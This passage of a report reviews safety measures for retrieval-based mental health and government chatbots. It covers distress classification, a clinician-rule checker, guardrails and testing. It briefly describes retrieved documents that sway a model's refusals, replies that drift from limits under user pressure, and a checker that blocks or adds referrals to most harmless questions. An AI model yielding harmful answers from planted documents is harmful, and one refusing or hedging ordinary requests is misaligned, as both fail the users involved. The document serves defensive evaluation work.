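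Retrieval helped more in a study where the collection held examples of risk instead of advice. Wysa, a company that makes a mental health chatbot, had therapists label messages as showing, for instance, a panic attack, child abuse or no risk. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six models classified 1,680 messages with and without similar labelled conversations to refer to. Accuracy rose significantly for four models. The weakest, GPT-4.1 nano, improved from 48.3% to 72.7%, and the share of panic attacks it recognised rose from 16.3% to 73.6%. It still missed half the messages about child abuse.

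False alarms also rose with retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly cleared 90.1% of the harmless messages without retrieval and 75.2% with it, and its overall accuracy did not improve. All the researchers work for Wysa, and they tested this step apart from the product's other safeguards. The result suggests that an operator who wants retrieval to help detect distress should collect labelled examples of what people write, since a treatment manual contains few such examples.

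Trials with people have mostly tested complete products. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and describes four chatbots that retrieved from curated sources, including a version of Woebot with generative parts. *Safety and User Experience* describes a two-week randomised trial that compared this version with Woebot's rules-based version in 160 adults. The trial can show what generative AI adds, but measuring the effect of the documents would require another group using the same model without them. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) also compared products, randomly assigning 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, ChatGPT or a control group.

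### Clinicians' rules as a separate check

Clinical judgment can also go into a check on the finished reply. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built one from four rules that two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology revised and finalised:

1. If the message signals a crisis or concerns self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis line or emergency number.
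2. If the person's distress or difficulty in functioning is moderate or worse, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
3. The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication it names.
4. If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numeric target.

The check doesn't use retrieval. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers 15 factual questions about the message and the reply, and ordinary code searches the reply for the American numbers 988 and 911. The code then applies the rules, much as the eligibility programs for New York's benefits do. For example, if a message shows moderate distress, mild difficulty in functioning and no sign of a crisis, the code takes the higher of the two grades. The second rule then requires a referral, but the first doesn't require a crisis line. A mathematical solver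 proved that the rules are consistent, but this doesn't ensure that the model answers the factual questions correctly.

Lyu and colleagues compared this check with the same model used as an ordinary judge, with the same rules in its prompt. The two reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. The judge required adding a crisis number to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. When the same model was asked only whether the reply contained a crisis resource, its answer was yes for 54 of those 55. The code can't make this mistake, because it finds the number by matching text.

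Among the 81 messages that needed no crisis line according to the clinicians' labels, the judge raised 23 false alarms and the rule-based check raised 39. Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations, but 13 cases are too few to show a difference.

Most of the excessive caution came from how the code handled uncertainty. Whenever the model couldn't determine a fact, the code used the most cautious value, so an unknown level of distress counted as high. On 500 borderline but harmless health questions, the final version blocked 16.0% of the replies and added a referral to another 72.8%, leaving 56 replies unchanged. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the check isn't ready for use. It also evaluates one message and reply at a time, so it can't detect a risk that emerges over several messages or replies that gradually abandon a limit as the user pushes back.

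Its advantage is that staff can trace a wrong decision to a particular fact or rule and correct it. They would also have to adapt the rules to the service, because a ban on stating doses may suit a chatbot for the public but would make one for prescribers useless.

### Guardrails, tests and human help

Retrieved documents can change whether a model refuses a request, so an operator needs guardrails that don't depend on the answering model. A check on the user's message before the search can't be affected by the retrieved passages, and it could stop the request for a forged letter. A check on the finished answer can catch harm that wasn't apparent from the question. GOV.UK Chat has guardrails at both points. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also list screening the collection and filtering the retrieved passages. These measures make sense for official guidance, because a manual for fraud investigators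 can be sound and current but still unsuitable for the public.

The check for distress should cover the whole conversation. When it finds signs of danger, the system can show a message that staff wrote in advance. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a chatbot that did this, bypassing ChatGPT and giving crisis line details. A fixed message can't contain an invented phone number, but staff still have to check that the number is current and works in the user's country.

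Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if emergencies are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations involve an emergency, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 45 emergencies and 995 other conversations, so only about 4% of the alarms would be real. Cutting off every flagged conversation would deny nearly a thousand people an answer about the grant. It would be better to offer help first and then, unless the person is in immediate danger, answer the question.

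Safety tests should run with retrieval on, using the real index. *RAG-Safety-Bench* suggests useful variations, such as putting a document that contains the harmful answer into a test copy of the index. Staff should record refusals, abstentions, safe answers and harmful answers separately. They should also test scripted conversations in which the user hints at danger, declines help or keeps pressing, and rerun all the tests after each update.

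A small test can miss a real problem. If a system answers 1% of harmful requests, there is about a 60% chance that it will answer none of the 50 independent harmful requests in a test (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 5%.

Some conversations need to be handed to a person. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that the chatbots they reviewed had limited human oversight and that most crisis referral arrangements were underdeveloped. Before launch, the operator should decide who receives referrals, at what hours, and what happens when nobody is available. The despairing tenant may also need someone at the council to look at their housing problem, since the lost grant is part of why they came to the chatbot.
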